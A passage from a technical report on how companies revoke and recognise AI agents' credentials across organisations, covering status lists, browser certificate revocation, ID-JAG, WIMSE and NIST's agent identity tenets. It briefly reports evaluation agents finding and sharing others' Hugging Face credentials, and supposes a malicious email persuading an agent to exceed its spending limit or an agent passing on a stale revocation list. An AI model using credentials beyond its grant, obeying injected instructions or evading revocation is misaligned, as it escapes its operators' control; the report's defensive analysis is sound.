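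The company can shorten the delay by publishing an extra list as soon as it revokes the credential. A supplier that counts its copy's age from the download will then see the revocation within 15 minutes instead of 30. The supplier can also download a new list before accepting an unusually large order, even if its current copy hasn't expired.

The mail service would gain less. The agent's mail token expires at 10:40 anyway, and with a 15-minute list the service would refuse it by 10:30 at the latest, at least ten minutes sooner. This works only if the company put an index into the token when issuing it.

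### When the supplier has an old list

The caching time is only a recommendation for when to look for a new list. If the download fails, the supplier may keep using its old copy until that copy expires. If lists expire one hour after issue, the supplier could rely on the 10:00 list until 11:00.

The expiry time also limits how long an attacker can reuse an old list. An attacker who controls the connection can block new lists or send the supplier an old one, whose signature will still verify. The draft's sample list has a caching time of 12 hours but expires about 19 years after issue, so a developer who copied those values would let an attacker reuse the list for about 19 years. The draft recommends including an expiry time but doesn't require it. If a list has none, the supplier needs its own limit on the list's age.

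The old list could also come from the agent. Both the IETF and W3C specifications let the holder of a credential obtain the list and pass it on, so the relying party doesn't have to contact the issuer or its host. This protects privacy when the holder is honest, but a misbehaving agent could hand over the last list published before its revocation. The supplier should download the list itself, or accept only a very recent one from the agent.

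The operator gets no confirmation that the supplier has seen the revocation. The host's log may show a download from the supplier's network, but not whether the supplier looked up an index or which one. The operator has to ask the supplier or try the credential to find out whether the supplier now refuses the agent.

### The W3C's version

Longley and colleagues designed the W3C's Bitstring Status List for *verifiable credentials*, signed statements that a holder can show to others, such as proof that an agent works for a certain company. It uses the same idea as the IETF's list, but software for one format can't read the other without changes.

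| | IETF Token Status List | W3C Bitstring Status List |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Status of JWTs and related signed tokens | Status of verifiable credentials |
| Form of the list | A signed token | Another verifiable credential |
| Compression | ZLIB | GZIP |
| Index 0 | Right-most bit of the first byte | Left-most bit of the first byte |
| Minimum size | None | 131,072 entries, or 16 KB before compression |
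| Bits per entry | 1, 2, 4 or 8 | Any whole number from 1; software may support only 1 |
| Suspension | A value on the same list | A separate entry in the credential |
| Caching time | In seconds | In milliseconds |

Software that handles both formats is more likely to make the mistake with index 9 because the formats use opposite bit orders. It can also misread the caching time, which W3C lists give in milliseconds. A W3C list that should be kept for 15 minutes has the value 900,000. Software that reads this as seconds would keep the list for more than ten days, unless the list expired first.

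Each entry in the W3C format also has a stated purpose. A "revocation" entry is irreversible, while a "suspension" entry can be reversed. Entries can also signal that an updated credential is available or carry a custom message. A credential that supports both revocation and suspension normally has two entries, each with its own index. The company must include the suspension entry when it issues the credential, because it can't add one at 10:00. The supplier has to check both entries, or it may accept an agent whose credential is suspended but not revoked.

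The IETF format is more flexible here. The number of bits appears in the list, not in the credential, so an issuer could apparently switch from one bit to two later without reissuing credentials.

The W3C's minimum list size adds little data in practice. Longley and colleagues give an example of a 16 KB list with two revoked credentials that compresses to 135 bytes. The minimum protects privacy by preventing an issuer from publishing a list so short that each download narrows the holder down to a few possibilities.

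### What a large list hides

When the supplier downloads a list covering a million credentials, the issuer can't tell which one the supplier is checking. Both specifications rely on this effect, known as herd privacy or group privacy. A longer list hides each credential better but takes more data to download.

How well a status list hides which credential is being checked depends on how many credentials are in use, not on how many positions the list has. If a company with 1,000 agents uses a W3C list with 130,072 unused entries, a download still concerns one of the 1,000. If only the purchasing agent deals with a particular supplier, a request from that supplier's network address is enough to identify the agent. A separate company can host the list and keep such addresses from the issuer, and relay services can hide them from the host too.

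A dishonest issuer can defeat the protection by giving every credential its own list or web address, so that each download identifies one credential. A service that handles many credentials may notice that it is downloading almost as many lists as credentials. The issuer and the supplier can also share their records, which is much harder to detect.

Two suppliers that see the same combination of status list address and index can tell they have dealt with the same agent, because each combination is unique. Looker and colleagues recommend that issuers offer batches of single-use credentials, each with its own random index. This makes cutting off an agent more work for its operator. If the agent holds 200 single-use credentials, the company has to change 200 entries, and the agent can still pay for an order with any credential the company misses. Changing all the entries at once may also show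 outsiders that they belong together. The purchasing agent's suppliers know whose agent it is, so single-use credentials would bring the company little benefit.

A competitor can also download the list every 15 minutes and count how many credentials the company revokes. Random indices and unused entries make this count harder to interpret, and the issuer can add decoys that change status without belonging to a real credential. Longley and colleagues warn that decoys can harm privacy if they don't behave like real entries, because an observer can identify them and exclude them from the count.

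Privacy can also conflict with record-keeping. Suppose the supplier accepted an order at 10:20 on the basis of the 10:00 list, and the company refuses to pay because it had revoked the agent at 10:02. The supplier could use the signed list to prove what it knew at the time. But Looker and colleagues recommend deleting lists that a service no longer needs. They also let hosts choose whether to provide old lists on request, but advise against it without a strong reason. A supplier that takes orders from agents probably has such a reason, and the contract could state how long the supplier keeps the lists and who pays for orders placed after a revocation but before the supplier learns of it.

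### How finished the specifications are

Bitstring Status List became a W3C Recommendation on 15 May 2025.

The IETF document is close to publication. The Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), which approves IETF standards, invited final comments on version 13 in October 2025 (*Last Call*, 2025). Four of its members then raised objections that had to be settled before approval. Three withdrew theirs in January 2026 after discussion and revisions. The fourth, Roman Danyliw, who had also questioned whether the work fell within the OAuth group's charter, withdrew his on 4 June. The IESG approved the document the same day, according to the IETF's history.

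A week later the RFC Editor, which prepares documents for publication, paused work until the authors answered some questions. Christian Bormann (2026), one of the authors, discussed formatting, references, code samples and placeholder numbers with the editors by email that month, none of which concerned how the lists work. The authors submitted version 21 on 21 June. On 24 November 2026 it was still in the RFC Editor's first edit and had not become an RFC.

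Both formats are *emerging* for agents. An issuer changes the status bit the same way for an agent's credential as for a person's, but neither format has a long record of production use, and the best-known large project, the European digital identity wallet, is for people. The company also can't assume that its supplier supports either format. Software that doesn't recognise the status field will typically ignore it and accept the agent's credential until the 30 days are over.

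## Checking the status of millions of credentials

The supplier in the running example may need to check a few thousand agents' credentials. Web browsers check credentials on a much larger scale, and their history is the best evidence of the resources status checking requires and how it fails.

A web certificate is a statement, signed by a *certificate authority*, that a public key belongs to a particular website. A browser checks the certificate when it opens an encrypted connection. If someone steals the site's private key, the authority can revoke the certificate, but news of the revocation then has to reach every browser.

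### Why revocation lists grew

The traditional method is the *certificate revocation list* (CRL), in which an authority publishes the serial numbers of certificates it has revoked. Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025) reports about 3,000 active lists with a combined size of 300 MB. A browser that downloaded all of them once a day would use about 9 GB a month.

The lists grew along with the web. Authorities issue tens of millions of certificates a day, and a certificate can last up to 398 days. Schanck (2025), in *Clubcards for the WebPKI*, reports that authorities add tens of thousands of entries to the lists each day and remove about as many because the certificates have expired.

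Long lists are expensive for the authorities too. In 2014 a flaw called Heartbleed exposed private keys on many web servers, and authorities had to revoke certificates in bulk. Schanck cites an estimate by the network company Cloudflare that the longer lists added $400,000 to one authority's monthly bandwidth bill.

### Why asking about each certificate didn't work

The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) lets a browser check one certificate at a time with the authority, much as a service checks a token with its issuer through introspection. The browser downloads very little, but the authority learns which website someone at a given network address is visiting. Browsers usually sent these queries unencrypted, so anyone watching the connection could learn this too.

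The queries also slowed browsing. Mozilla found that a typical OCSP request delayed the connection by 100 milliseconds. The authorities' servers had a reputation for being overloaded and unstable, according to heise online's *Schedule published*. Browsers would have blocked many legitimate sites if they had refused to open a site whenever the authority failed to answer, so they commonly opened it anyway. But an attacker who can intercept a connection can also block the query, so the check failed in the situation it was meant for. Feisty Duck's *The Slow Death of OCSP* (2025) concludes that browsers either didn't check OCSP or did so in a way that gave no security benefit.

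One attempted remedy was *stapling*, where the website fetches a recent answer from the authority and sends it with its certificate. This removes the privacy problem, and Firefox used a stapled answer for 28% of its checks when CRLite was off. But an attacker using a stolen certificate can leave the answer out, unless the certificate includes a marker that makes stapling compulsory. ISRG runs the free certificate authority Let's Encrypt, and its *Ending OCSP* reports that only a very small percentage of subscribers requested that marker. An agent that can choose whether to present proof of its own status could also leave it out.

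Let's Encrypt switched off its OCSP service on 6 August 2025. Aas (2025), in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*, gives privacy as the main reason and the burden of running the service as the second. At its peak earlier that year, the service received about 340 billion requests a month. A content delivery network, which stores copies of answers near users, handled more than 140,000 requests a second, and Let's Encrypt's own servers handled 15,000.

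Short certificate lifetimes made it easier for Let's Encrypt to shut down its OCSP service. It stopped putting OCSP addresses into its certificates in May 2025, and 90 days later every certificate that contained one had expired.

### How Firefox fits all revocations into a few megabytes

Mozilla's replacement for OCSP, CRLite, goes back to downloading the data in advance but makes it much smaller. Its servers collect the certificates that authorities have recorded in public logs, along with all the revocation lists. They then pack the result into a data structure that Schanck calls a *clubcard*:

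1. Mozilla builds a first filter that flags every revoked certificate and, by chance, a small share of the valid ones.
2. It runs all the valid certificates through this filter and notes the false alarms. It can do this because it has a record of every certificate in the set.
3. It builds a second filter that separates the revoked certificates from the false alarms.
4. Firefox downloads both filters. It treats a certificate as revoked only if it matches both.

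Suppose an authority has revoked 10,000 of a million certificates, and the first filter wrongly marks one valid certificate in 64 as revoked. The second filter then has to separate about 15,500 valid certificates from the 10,000 revoked ones. The first filter needs about 6 bits for each revoked certificate, or 60,000 bits, and the second needs one bit for each of the 25,500 certificates it sorts. The total is about 85,500 bits, or 10.7 kB, plus a little overhead.

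Schanck simulated this case and measured an average of 11.1 kB. If the revoked certificates are a random selection, the theoretical minimum is 10.1 kB, which is the space needed to distinguish all the possible ways to choose 10,000 certificates from a million. Real revocations are not random, and some authorities revoke a much larger share of their certificates than others. Clubcards save space by encoding each authority's certificates separately. On 31 October 2024, Mozilla's servers recorded 903 million live certificates and 8.7 million revoked ones. The clubcard for all of them was 7.0 MB, or about 6.4 bits per revoked certificate. Without separating the authorities, even a perfect encoding would have needed about 8.8 MB.

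An IETF status list for the simulated case takes about 13.7 KB. Switching to clubcards would save perhaps 3 KB per download, which hardly justifies the extra complexity. Mozilla needed clubcards because web certificates don't contain a position in a status list, but a company that issues credentials to agents can include one from the start. A list with spare positions also covers a new credential immediately, whereas CRLite can miss a certificate that was just added to the public logs.

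### What browsers achieve in practice

Mozilla enabled CRLite for all desktop users with Firefox 137 in 2025. The table compares CRLite with the alternatives, using Mozilla's figures for the first three rows.

| Method | What it covers | Time between updates | Data to download |
|---|---|---|---|
| All revocation lists | All published revocations | Varies by authority | 300 MB for each full copy |
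| Chrome's CRLSets | About 1% of revocations | One day | 600 kB for a recent set |
| Firefox's CRLite | All revocations in Mozilla's data | 12 hours | 300 kB a day on average |
| Six-day certificates | Every certificate of this type | None; each expires after 160 hours | None |

Chrome's sets cover only 1% of revocations, but this is more defensible than it sounds because Google selects which ones to include and has given priority to stolen keys. Mozilla objects that about half of all revocations come without a stated reason and that some of these probably involve undisclosed security problems, so it checks all revocations.

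In Firefox Nightly, the test version of the browser, CRLite handled about 93% of revocation checks. Another 5% were for certificates that the downloaded data didn't cover, which Schanck thinks were mostly new or issued by private authorities. The last 2% came from users who had not downloaded any data. In one experiment, CRLite also cut the average time to set up a connection from 172 to 143 milliseconds, mainly because Firefox no longer had to wait for OCSP answers.

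More frequent updates use more bandwidth. Schanck estimates that updates every six hours would require 493 kB per user a day, compared with 150 kB for updates every 48 hours, though the 48-hour figure also assumes that users download a full copy less often. The purchasing agent could make 10,800 calls in six hours, and 21,600 in the 12 hours between Firefox's current updates. The web's experience is good evidence that status data can be small, private and nearly complete, but it offers little evidence on whether access can be cut off within minutes.

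### Letting certificates expire

Let's Encrypt has also shortened its certificates' lifetimes. Since January 2026, any subscriber has been able to get one lasting 160 hours, just under a week. In *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, McPherrin (2026) argues that revocation is unreliable and that many relying parties stay exposed until a compromised certificate expires, which can take 90 days. Industry rules don't require certificates this short-lived to contain revocation information (webhosting.today, *Let's Encrypt changes its root certificates on May 13*, 2026).

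With current CRLite data, Firefox stops trusting a stolen certificate much sooner than it would by waiting for a 160-hour certificate to expire. Expiry is more dependable, though, because almost any software that verifies certificates will reject an expired one, while CRLite protects only Firefox users.

Few sites have switched to six-day certificates. In July 2026 the vast majority of Let's Encrypt's certificates still lasted 90 days, according to its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*. Let's Encrypt has no plan to make six-day certificates the default, because not all of its subscribers have automated renewal. It will reduce the maximum certificate lifetime to 45 days by February 2028, ahead of an industry limit of 47 days that takes effect in March 2029.

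Credentials that last only minutes are practical for agents because an agent's software can renew them automatically from the start, whereas website owners have needed years to automate certificate renewal.

### Personal credentials in Europe

The European Union's digital identity wallet, a phone app for documents such as identity cards and driving licences, could become the first very large user of the IETF's status lists. In August 2025, the IETF's *Shepherd writeup*, a report that accompanied the specification to the steering group, stated that the wallet project referred to the specification and was waiting for its publication. The writeup lists six implementations, including a credential issuer from Bundesdruckerei, Germany's federal printing company, and a software library for Italy's wallet.

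Member states have to offer a wallet by 24 December 2026. Italy opened its wallet to the public on 23 November, joining Denmark's and France's as the only ones live, according to Biometric Update's *Italy opens digital ID wallet to public with legally valid driving licenses*. Romania plans a limited beta on 22 December and a public launch on 14 January, according to Biometric Update's *Romania sets January 14 launch for national EUDI Wallet* (2026).

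A Latvian official nevertheless said in early December that practically no country would meet the deadline (Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026)). The two accounts may differ over what counts as a wallet. The Commission was still working on certification requirements, and in November its official register listed no national wallet as certified. One industry expert quoted in Biometric Update's *EUDI Wallets on track for uneven launch and hesitant relying parties* thought meeting all the formal requirements could take until late 2027.

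Tests between countries have given mixed results. At an event the Commission organised in late 2025, 74% of 570 tests between participants' systems succeeded, but only 44% of 101 tests against the project's reference software did, according to Biometric Update's *EU Commission doubtful all member states will be able launch EUDI wallets* (2026). The article doesn't give a separate result for revocation. Even a high pass rate would show only that two systems can exchange credentials, not how soon a shop or public office refuses a revoked one. Italy's wallet hasn't been open long enough to show that, so web certificates remain the better guide to how status checking performs in use.

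### The load for 10,000 agents

Suppose a company publishes a status list for a million credentials, 1% of them revoked, and 1,000 relying parties download it every 15 minutes. Each party downloads the list 96 times a day, so the host serves 96,000 copies of a 13.7 KB list, or about 1.3 GB a day before signatures and metadata.

The total rises to about 2.3 GB if the company publishes the list as a JWT, because that format converts the compressed array into text twice and each conversion adds a third to its size. The host would still send only about 0.2 megabits a second on average, well within the capacity of an ordinary home connection. The compact binary version of the format avoids the conversion to text.

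If the relying parties instead use introspection for every call, a single company's 10,000 agents, each making 30 calls a minute, generate 5,000 queries a second, or 432 million a day. That is a third of the peak load on Let's Encrypt's own OCSP servers, and 4,500 times as many requests as the relying parties would make with the list. Let's Encrypt's experience shows that an organisation can run a service of this size, but may later decide it is not worth the expense.

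The list's advantage depends on long-lived credentials, because every reissued token takes a new position in the list. The next table assumes that each of the 10,000 agents holds one credential at a time. Its last column assumes a new list every 15 minutes and a delay of up to 30 minutes before a relying party sees a revocation.

| Credential lifetime | New list positions a day | Most calls per agent after a cut-off, expiry only | Most calls with a status list |
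|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2,880,000 | 150 | 150 |
| 1 hour | 240,000 | 1,800 | 900 |
| 1 day | 10,000 | 43,200 | 900 |
| 30 days | About 333 | 1,296,000 | 900 |

With five-minute tokens, the company would still have to issue about 33 tokens a second, which would fill a million-position list about every eight hours without reducing the worst-case number of calls. With 30-day credentials, a list cuts the worst case by more than 99.9%. A list of ten thousand credentials with 1% revoked would compress to a few hundred bytes at most, so the signature and metadata could take up more space than the statuses.

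If a serious incident led the company to revoke half of a million credentials at random, the list would grow to 122 KB and the daily traffic to nearly 12 GB. Looker and colleagues give a size of only 144 bytes for a list on which every credential is revoked. That list is so small because it is as uniform as one with no revocations.

Schanck's calculations for web certificates show the same effect. An authority with 180 million certificates, 0.1% of them revoked, would contribute about 0.29 MB to a clubcard. If it then revoked all 14 million certificates from one week, its share would grow to 10.6 MB. With the certificates also grouped by expiry date, its share after that mass revocation would be only 0.27 MB, because the revoked certificates would mostly fall in the same groups.

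A company could therefore put credentials that it would probably revoke at the same time, such as those of all agents from one vendor, on the same list. This would reduce privacy somewhat, because the list would reveal each agent's vendor.

### Which credentials belong on a list

A credential should just expire if its lifetime is shorter than roughly the longest time a revocation can take to reach a relying party through the status list. In the example, that time is 30 minutes.

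The purchasing agent's 30-day supplier credential belongs on a status list. If the company isn't sure that the supplier checks the list, it would be sensible to also shorten the credential's life to one day and reissue it daily. Expiry alone would then limit the agent to 43,200 calls after a cut-off instead of almost 1.3 million. That is still far too many purchase orders, so the list remains necessary. For one-hour tokens, a list halves the worst case, but issuing 15-minute tokens instead would reduce it further with no change at the relying party.

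Neither method is fast enough for a large payment, but payments are a small fraction of an agent's calls, so the supplier could query the issuer about each one.

A contract with a supplier should also require it to refuse credentials once its copy of the status list has expired. Otherwise the supplier might accept credentials without a current status check, as browsers did with certificates when OCSP gave no answer.

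For AI agents, status lists remain *emerging*. Independent implementations exist, and compressed status data already works in Firefox at a scale no company's agents will approach. But Mozilla could turn on CRLite for all its desktop users with one software release, whereas 1,000 suppliers would each have to decide to check a list and then build or buy the software to do it. The IETF's write-up lists implementations for wallets, issuers and general access control, and doesn't mention agents. It is evidence that the format is technically ready, but not that anyone uses it to stop an agent.

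## Recognising an agent from another organisation

The supplier can refuse the purchasing agent only if it can tell the agent apart from the company's other programs and from the manager herself. The company can identify the agent from its agent directory, but the supplier has no access to that directory and has to rely on the information sent with the request and anything the request links to.

Suppose the agent orders 40 office chairs for 4,800. Before shipping them, the supplier needs four answers:

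1. Which agent is this? The supplier needs a stable identifier so that it can later block this agent and nothing else.
2. Who answers for it? Somebody has to pay for the chairs or explain why the order was a mistake.
3. What may it do? The company may have capped the agent's orders at 5,000.
4. Where can the supplier check the agent's status, or report a problem?

Reporting matters because the supplier may notice trouble before the company does. At 30 calls a minute, the agent could place the same order twelve times in 24 seconds, and the supplier's warehouse staff might spot the duplicates.

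An ordinary login is a poor way to answer these questions. Dominic Forrest of the biometrics company iProov argued at a 2026 conference that a service given only a passkey or password can't tell whether a person or an agent authorised an action (Biometric Update, *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*). iProov sells face checks as the remedy, but the problem exists whether or not they are the right fix.

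An agent can also present a genuine credential that was issued to someone else, and checking that the credential is valid doesn't reveal who is using it. For example, OpenAI's agents found and shared working Hugging Face credentials when they attacked the AI platform during cybersecurity evaluations in 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*.

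### One exchange through the company's identity provider

For companies that already do business together, the most developed proposal is the *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (ID-JAG; Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026), the basis of Cross App Access. It builds on single sign-on, where staff log in to outside services through their employer's identity provider. A supplier that already accepts a company's identity provider for logins can also accept that provider's statements about an agent.

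In an ordinary OAuth connection between two applications, the identity provider sees nothing. With ID-JAG, every new connection goes through it. The exchange for the office chairs would run like this:

1. The manager signs in to the purchasing application through the company's identity provider. The application receives an *identity assertion*, a signed token that identifies her.
2. The agent sends this assertion to the identity provider and requests a grant addressed to the supplier's authorization server.
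3. The identity provider checks the company's policy. If the policy allows the connection, the provider signs the grant and returns it.
4. The agent presents the grant to the supplier's authorization server, where it has a separate registration as a client.
5. The supplier's server checks the grant's signature, audience and expiry time, and confirms that it names this client. It then works out which customer account belongs to the manager and applies its own policy, which may allow less than the agent requested.
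6. The supplier's server issues an access token, and the agent orders the chairs with it.

The agent can't skip the middle steps by sending the identity assertion straight to the supplier, because OpenID Connect intends such tokens only for the application that requested them and for their issuer. The grant is a new token with the supplier's server as its audience. For this order it could contain the following fields:

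| Field | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| iss | The company's identity provider | Names the signer |
| sub | The manager | Names the person whose authority the agent uses |
| aud | The supplier's authorization server | Names the only server that should accept the grant |
| client_id | The agent's identifier at the supplier | Names the program |
| jti | A unique identifier | Lets the supplier recognise a reused grant |
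| iat and exp | 09:58 and 10:03 | Limit the grant's life |
| scope (optional) | Create orders | Limits the agent's permissions |
| authorization_details (optional) | At most 5,000 an order | Limits them more precisely |

Two of these fields can cause trouble in an emergency. The agent's identifier at the supplier may differ from its identifier at the company's identity provider, so the supplier may not recognise the internal identifier when an operator phones to have the agent blocked. The company should record both. The "sub" value can also be ambiguous if the identity provider serves many customers from one address. Parecki and colleagues require the value to be unique only in combination with the issuer and the customer's "tenant" identifier, so a supplier that ignores the tenant could confuse two people at different companies.

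The company can stop the agent at step 3, because a suspended agent gets no further grants. But the supplier's server issues and controls its own access tokens, which the company can't revoke. Suppose grants last five minutes and the supplier's access tokens last an hour. If the agent obtained a grant at 10:01, it can exchange that grant until 10:06 and use the resulting access token until 11:06. It could therefore make up to 1,920 calls in the 64 minutes after its suspension at 10:02.

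In general, the longest delay is the lifetime of a grant plus the lifetime of an access token. With five-minute access tokens, it would be ten minutes, or 300 calls. If the supplier's server also issues a refresh token, the agent no longer needs the identity provider, and the company's suspension may have no effect at the supplier until somebody there acts.

The grant's required fields don't specify where the supplier can check for a later revocation. The optional "sub_id" field uses the same identifier format as the security events that companies exchange through shared signals, which could help the supplier match an incoming notice to the right account. But the field identifies the manager, so a supplier that acted on it alone would cut off her access as well as the agent's.

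The supplier may also create a local account automatically when it receives a grant for someone new, and that account can outlive the grant. NIST suggests that the System for Cross-domain Identity Management (SCIM), a standard for creating and removing accounts in other organisations' systems, could be used to revoke agent identities too. It would help with leftover accounts if the supplier supports it.

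ID-JAG also assumes that the agent acts for a person, so it doesn't fit well when an agent reorders printer paper every night on the company's authority rather than a particular employee's. And the supplier needs a login arrangement with each of its 500 customers. A large supplier may already have these, but a small one whose customers log in with passwords would have to set them all up.

The ID-JAG specification is a working-group draft. Version 04 is dated 21 May 2026 and was due to expire on 22 November, so implementers should check for a newer version. It combines two finished OAuth standards, one for exchanging tokens and one for using a JWT as a grant, with a framework for crossing organisational boundaries. That framework was still a draft in June, according to the IETF's list, which also includes a draft that fixes a vulnerability in how the older JWT standard handles audiences. Okta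 already sells a product that depends on Cross App Access, so the design is in commercial use although the specification isn't final.

This report rates ID-JAG as *frontier*, because the weaker result determines the rating and the working group can still change the text. It is closer to *emerging* than any other proposal for agents that work across company boundaries.

### Identifying the running program with WIMSE

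ID-JAG names a registered client but doesn't identify the copy of the software that is making the request. Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (WIMSE), another IETF working group, is developing credentials for that purpose. One design works as follows:

1. The company's identity server gives the running agent a *Workload Identity Token*. This signed JWT contains the workload's name, an expiry time and a public key. The agent holds the matching private key.
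2. For each call, the agent uses the private key to sign a *Workload Proof Token*. It contains the address of the supplier's service, a very near expiry time, a unique identifier and a fingerprint of the identity token. If the agent sends an access token as well, the proof includes its fingerprint too.
3. The agent sends these tokens with its request.
4. The supplier verifies the identity token with the company's public key. It then takes the agent's public key from the identity token and uses it to verify the proof.
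5. The supplier decides separately whether the agent may place the order.

DPoP also makes an agent sign each request, but the agent creates its own key, which has no name attached. In WIMSE, the company vouches that a key belongs to a particular workload. The fingerprints stop anyone who intercepts a request from pairing the proof with a different token.

If the supplier requires a valid identity token on every call, the company has a second way to end access, which is to stop issuing those tokens. Suppose identity tokens last 15 minutes and the supplier's access tokens last an hour. If the company stops issuing identity tokens at 10:02, the agent's last one expires by 10:17. The agent can make at most 450 calls in that time, even though its access token may remain valid for much longer. The supplier doesn't have to receive a notice or look anything up.

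The supplier needs an authentic copy of each customer's public keys, including the company's, and an update whenever those keys change. The workload's name starts with the organisation's domain, but the supplier can use this to identify who runs the agent only if it has already linked that domain to a customer account. The name also doesn't include a spending limit, so a supplier that treats recognition as permission might ship any order from a workload it recognises.

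WIMSE and OAuth can work together. Another draft on the IETF's list, from March 2026, lets software authenticate to an OAuth authorization server with a SPIFFE identity document, including one in WIMSE's token format. The purchasing agent could authenticate this way when it requests a grant.

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) proposes tying an agent's identity to more than a key. The identity would include claims such as a signature of the agent's current code and model, which a service would validate before every critical operation. The supplier would then have to know which models and versions the company has approved. It seems simpler for the company to make that check itself and refuse an identity token to any copy of the agent that fails.

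WIMSE is *frontier* for agents from other organisations because its specifications are unfinished. SPIFFE has long been used inside single companies, but that isn't evidence of maturity here, because the difficult part is trust between companies.

### When the two have never met

An agent looking for the cheapest chairs may contact a supplier that has no login arrangement with the company and no copy of its keys. Several proposals are meant to let such a supplier recognise the agent without prior registration.

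*OAuth Client ID Metadata Document*, a working-group draft dated 1 March 2026, makes the agent's client identifier a web address. The supplier's authorization server fetches the document at that address, which describes the client and may include its public keys and contact details. Whoever controls the domain controls the document, so the supplier learns which domain the agent is associated with, but not whether the domain's owner pays its bills. A fraudster can also register a plausible domain in minutes.

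The company could also cut the agent off at several suppliers by removing the document or the keys in it. The removal would take effect at each supplier only when its server fetched the document again, and it wouldn't cancel access tokens that the server had already issued.

Another working-group draft, on attestation-based client authentication, covers individual copies of a program. An attester, which could be the agent's vendor, states that a particular copy is authentic and ties the statement to that copy's key. The copy shows the statement to the supplier's server, and the attester doesn't learn which supplier that is. The draft had reached version 09 by 25 May 2026.

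The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which many agents use to reach outside tools, bases its authorization rules on OAuth. In the November 2025 version, a tool server shows the agent which authorization server it trusts, and the agent obtains a token for that tool server. The tool server must reject tokens meant for any other service and must not pass the agent's token on to other services.

That version also recommends the web-address identifiers just described. But MCP makes authorization optional, so a server can follow the protocol and still accept anyone. Where authorization is in place, the supplier's own issuer can revoke the token, but the protocol doesn't give the agent's company a way to do so.

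Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google introduced for communication between agents, uses *agent cards*, which are files that list an agent's name, provider, address, skills and accepted login methods. Since version 0.3, from July 2025, the provider can sign the card, so a reader that trusts the signing key can detect changes.

The card describes the agent that receives a request. The purchasing agent would read the card of the supplier's sales agent before contacting it, and the supplier would identify the purchasing agent through one of the login methods listed on that card. A signed card therefore mainly helps the purchasing agent identify the sales agent, whereas here the supplier needs to identify the purchasing agent. The card also lists what an agent offers to do, which is different from what its owner allows. Withdrawing an agent's authority at 10:02 doesn't invalidate the signature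 on its card.

The IETF's Web Bot Auth group works on cryptographic authentication for automated programs that visit websites (Flanagan, 2026, *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*). In the group's basic design, the operator of a bot publishes public keys on its own website. The bot signs parts of each request and indicates where the keys are. The site it visits then fetches the keys and verifies the signature.

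A shop can then tell the real bot from an impostor that copies its name. But if the operator is a vendor that signs for all its customers' agents with one key, the shop can identify the vendor but not the customer. Withdrawing that key would stop every customer's agent from being recognised, so it isn't a practical way to cut off just one.

| Proposal | Which agent? | Who answers for it? | What may it do? | Where to check or report? | Stage and date |
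|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID-JAG | The registered client | The company's identity provider and the named user | Optional limits, subject to the supplier's policy | No required field | Working-group draft, 21 May 2026 |
| WIMSE | The running workload | The domain that issued the identity | Needs a separate token | No common method; the identity expires | Working group active, November 2026 |
| Client ID metadata | The client at a web address | The domain's owner | Needs a separate token | Possibly a contact address | Working-group draft, 1 March 2026 |
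| MCP authorization | The OAuth client | Depends on how the client registered | The token's scope and audience | The supplier's own issuer | Published version, November 2025 |
| Signed A2A card | Mainly the agent receiving the request | The provider that signed the card | Lists skills, not permissions | Possibly the provider's website | Signing added July 2025 |
| Web Bot Auth | The holder of a published key | The key's publisher | Not covered | The publisher's list of keys | Working group active, October 2026 |

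The last question has the weakest answers, although a credential could also point to a status list. Support for reporting is even weaker, as none of these proposals provides a standard message that the supplier could use to tell the company its agent has just ordered 480 chairs.

### NIST's concept paper and ten tenets

In February 2026 NIST asked for comments on a project that would show how to apply existing identity standards to agents. NIST was considering MCP, OAuth, OpenID Connect, SPIFFE and SCIM, along with a NIST-backed method for expressing access rules. The concept paper focused the first effort on agents inside enterprises, where the organisation has more control, and excluded external agents from untrusted sources.

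NIST received around 650 emailed responses, most with dozens of pages of attachments. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads its identity programme, said that standards are normally much more mature when NIST begins this kind of work. One of the project's early decisions was to look at consumers' agents as well as enterprise ones. By November, NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* page offered a summary of the comments and invited feedback on a rolling basis. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that a September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to use for AI.)

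*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026) followed on 27 October, presenting ten principles. According to Biometric Update's summary, *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own accountable identity, separate from the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should become involved when the stakes are higher. The system should keep the agent's permissions separate from what the agent decides to attempt, and record its actions in a log that the agent can't alter.

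Separating permissions from decisions is especially useful for the purchasing agent. If a malicious email persuades the agent that it may spend 50,000, the supplier should still see the 5,000 limit that the company set outside the model. NIST says that "guardrails alone are insufficient", and several tenets have to work together to stop such an attack.

NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet. It plans demonstrations for enterprises and consumers, followed by a practice guide with example systems built from commercially available products. Until then, the tenets are a good list of requirements for a buyer, but they don't specify which message formats two companies should use.

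### Whether to extend OAuth or start again

NIST favours building on what exists. In an August post, it argued that many problems with agents are "the same issues that have plagued identity management systems for decades", and that using existing foundations will leave organisations better prepared for what comes later. The post was more a reminder of this than a new proposal. South's 2025 paper for the OpenID Foundation likewise recommended strict profiles of existing standards. According to Galluzzo, commenters to NIST disagree over whether standards should evolve or change radically, and more of them prefer evolution.

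In its reply to a NIST request for information, a group at the OpenID Foundation (2026) describes the identity infrastructure beneath agents as "still maturing in its use and deployment" and warns of a gap between what users expect from it and what organisations have implemented. Even a well-designed protocol for revoking access can fail because the supplier never switched it on.

Others doubt that identity systems designed for people can be extended to agents. The Kantara Initiative, an industry body for digital identity, first planned to extend its existing framework of identity risks to agents, but concluded that they needed a separate one. Anyone can create an agent without a standard process for issuing credentials, copy it many times, and run it for seconds or indefinitely. An agent can also gain new abilities while the level of trust assigned to it stays the same, which Kantara calls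 "identity drift". These findings support treating agents' risks separately, but don't by themselves show that agents need a new protocol.

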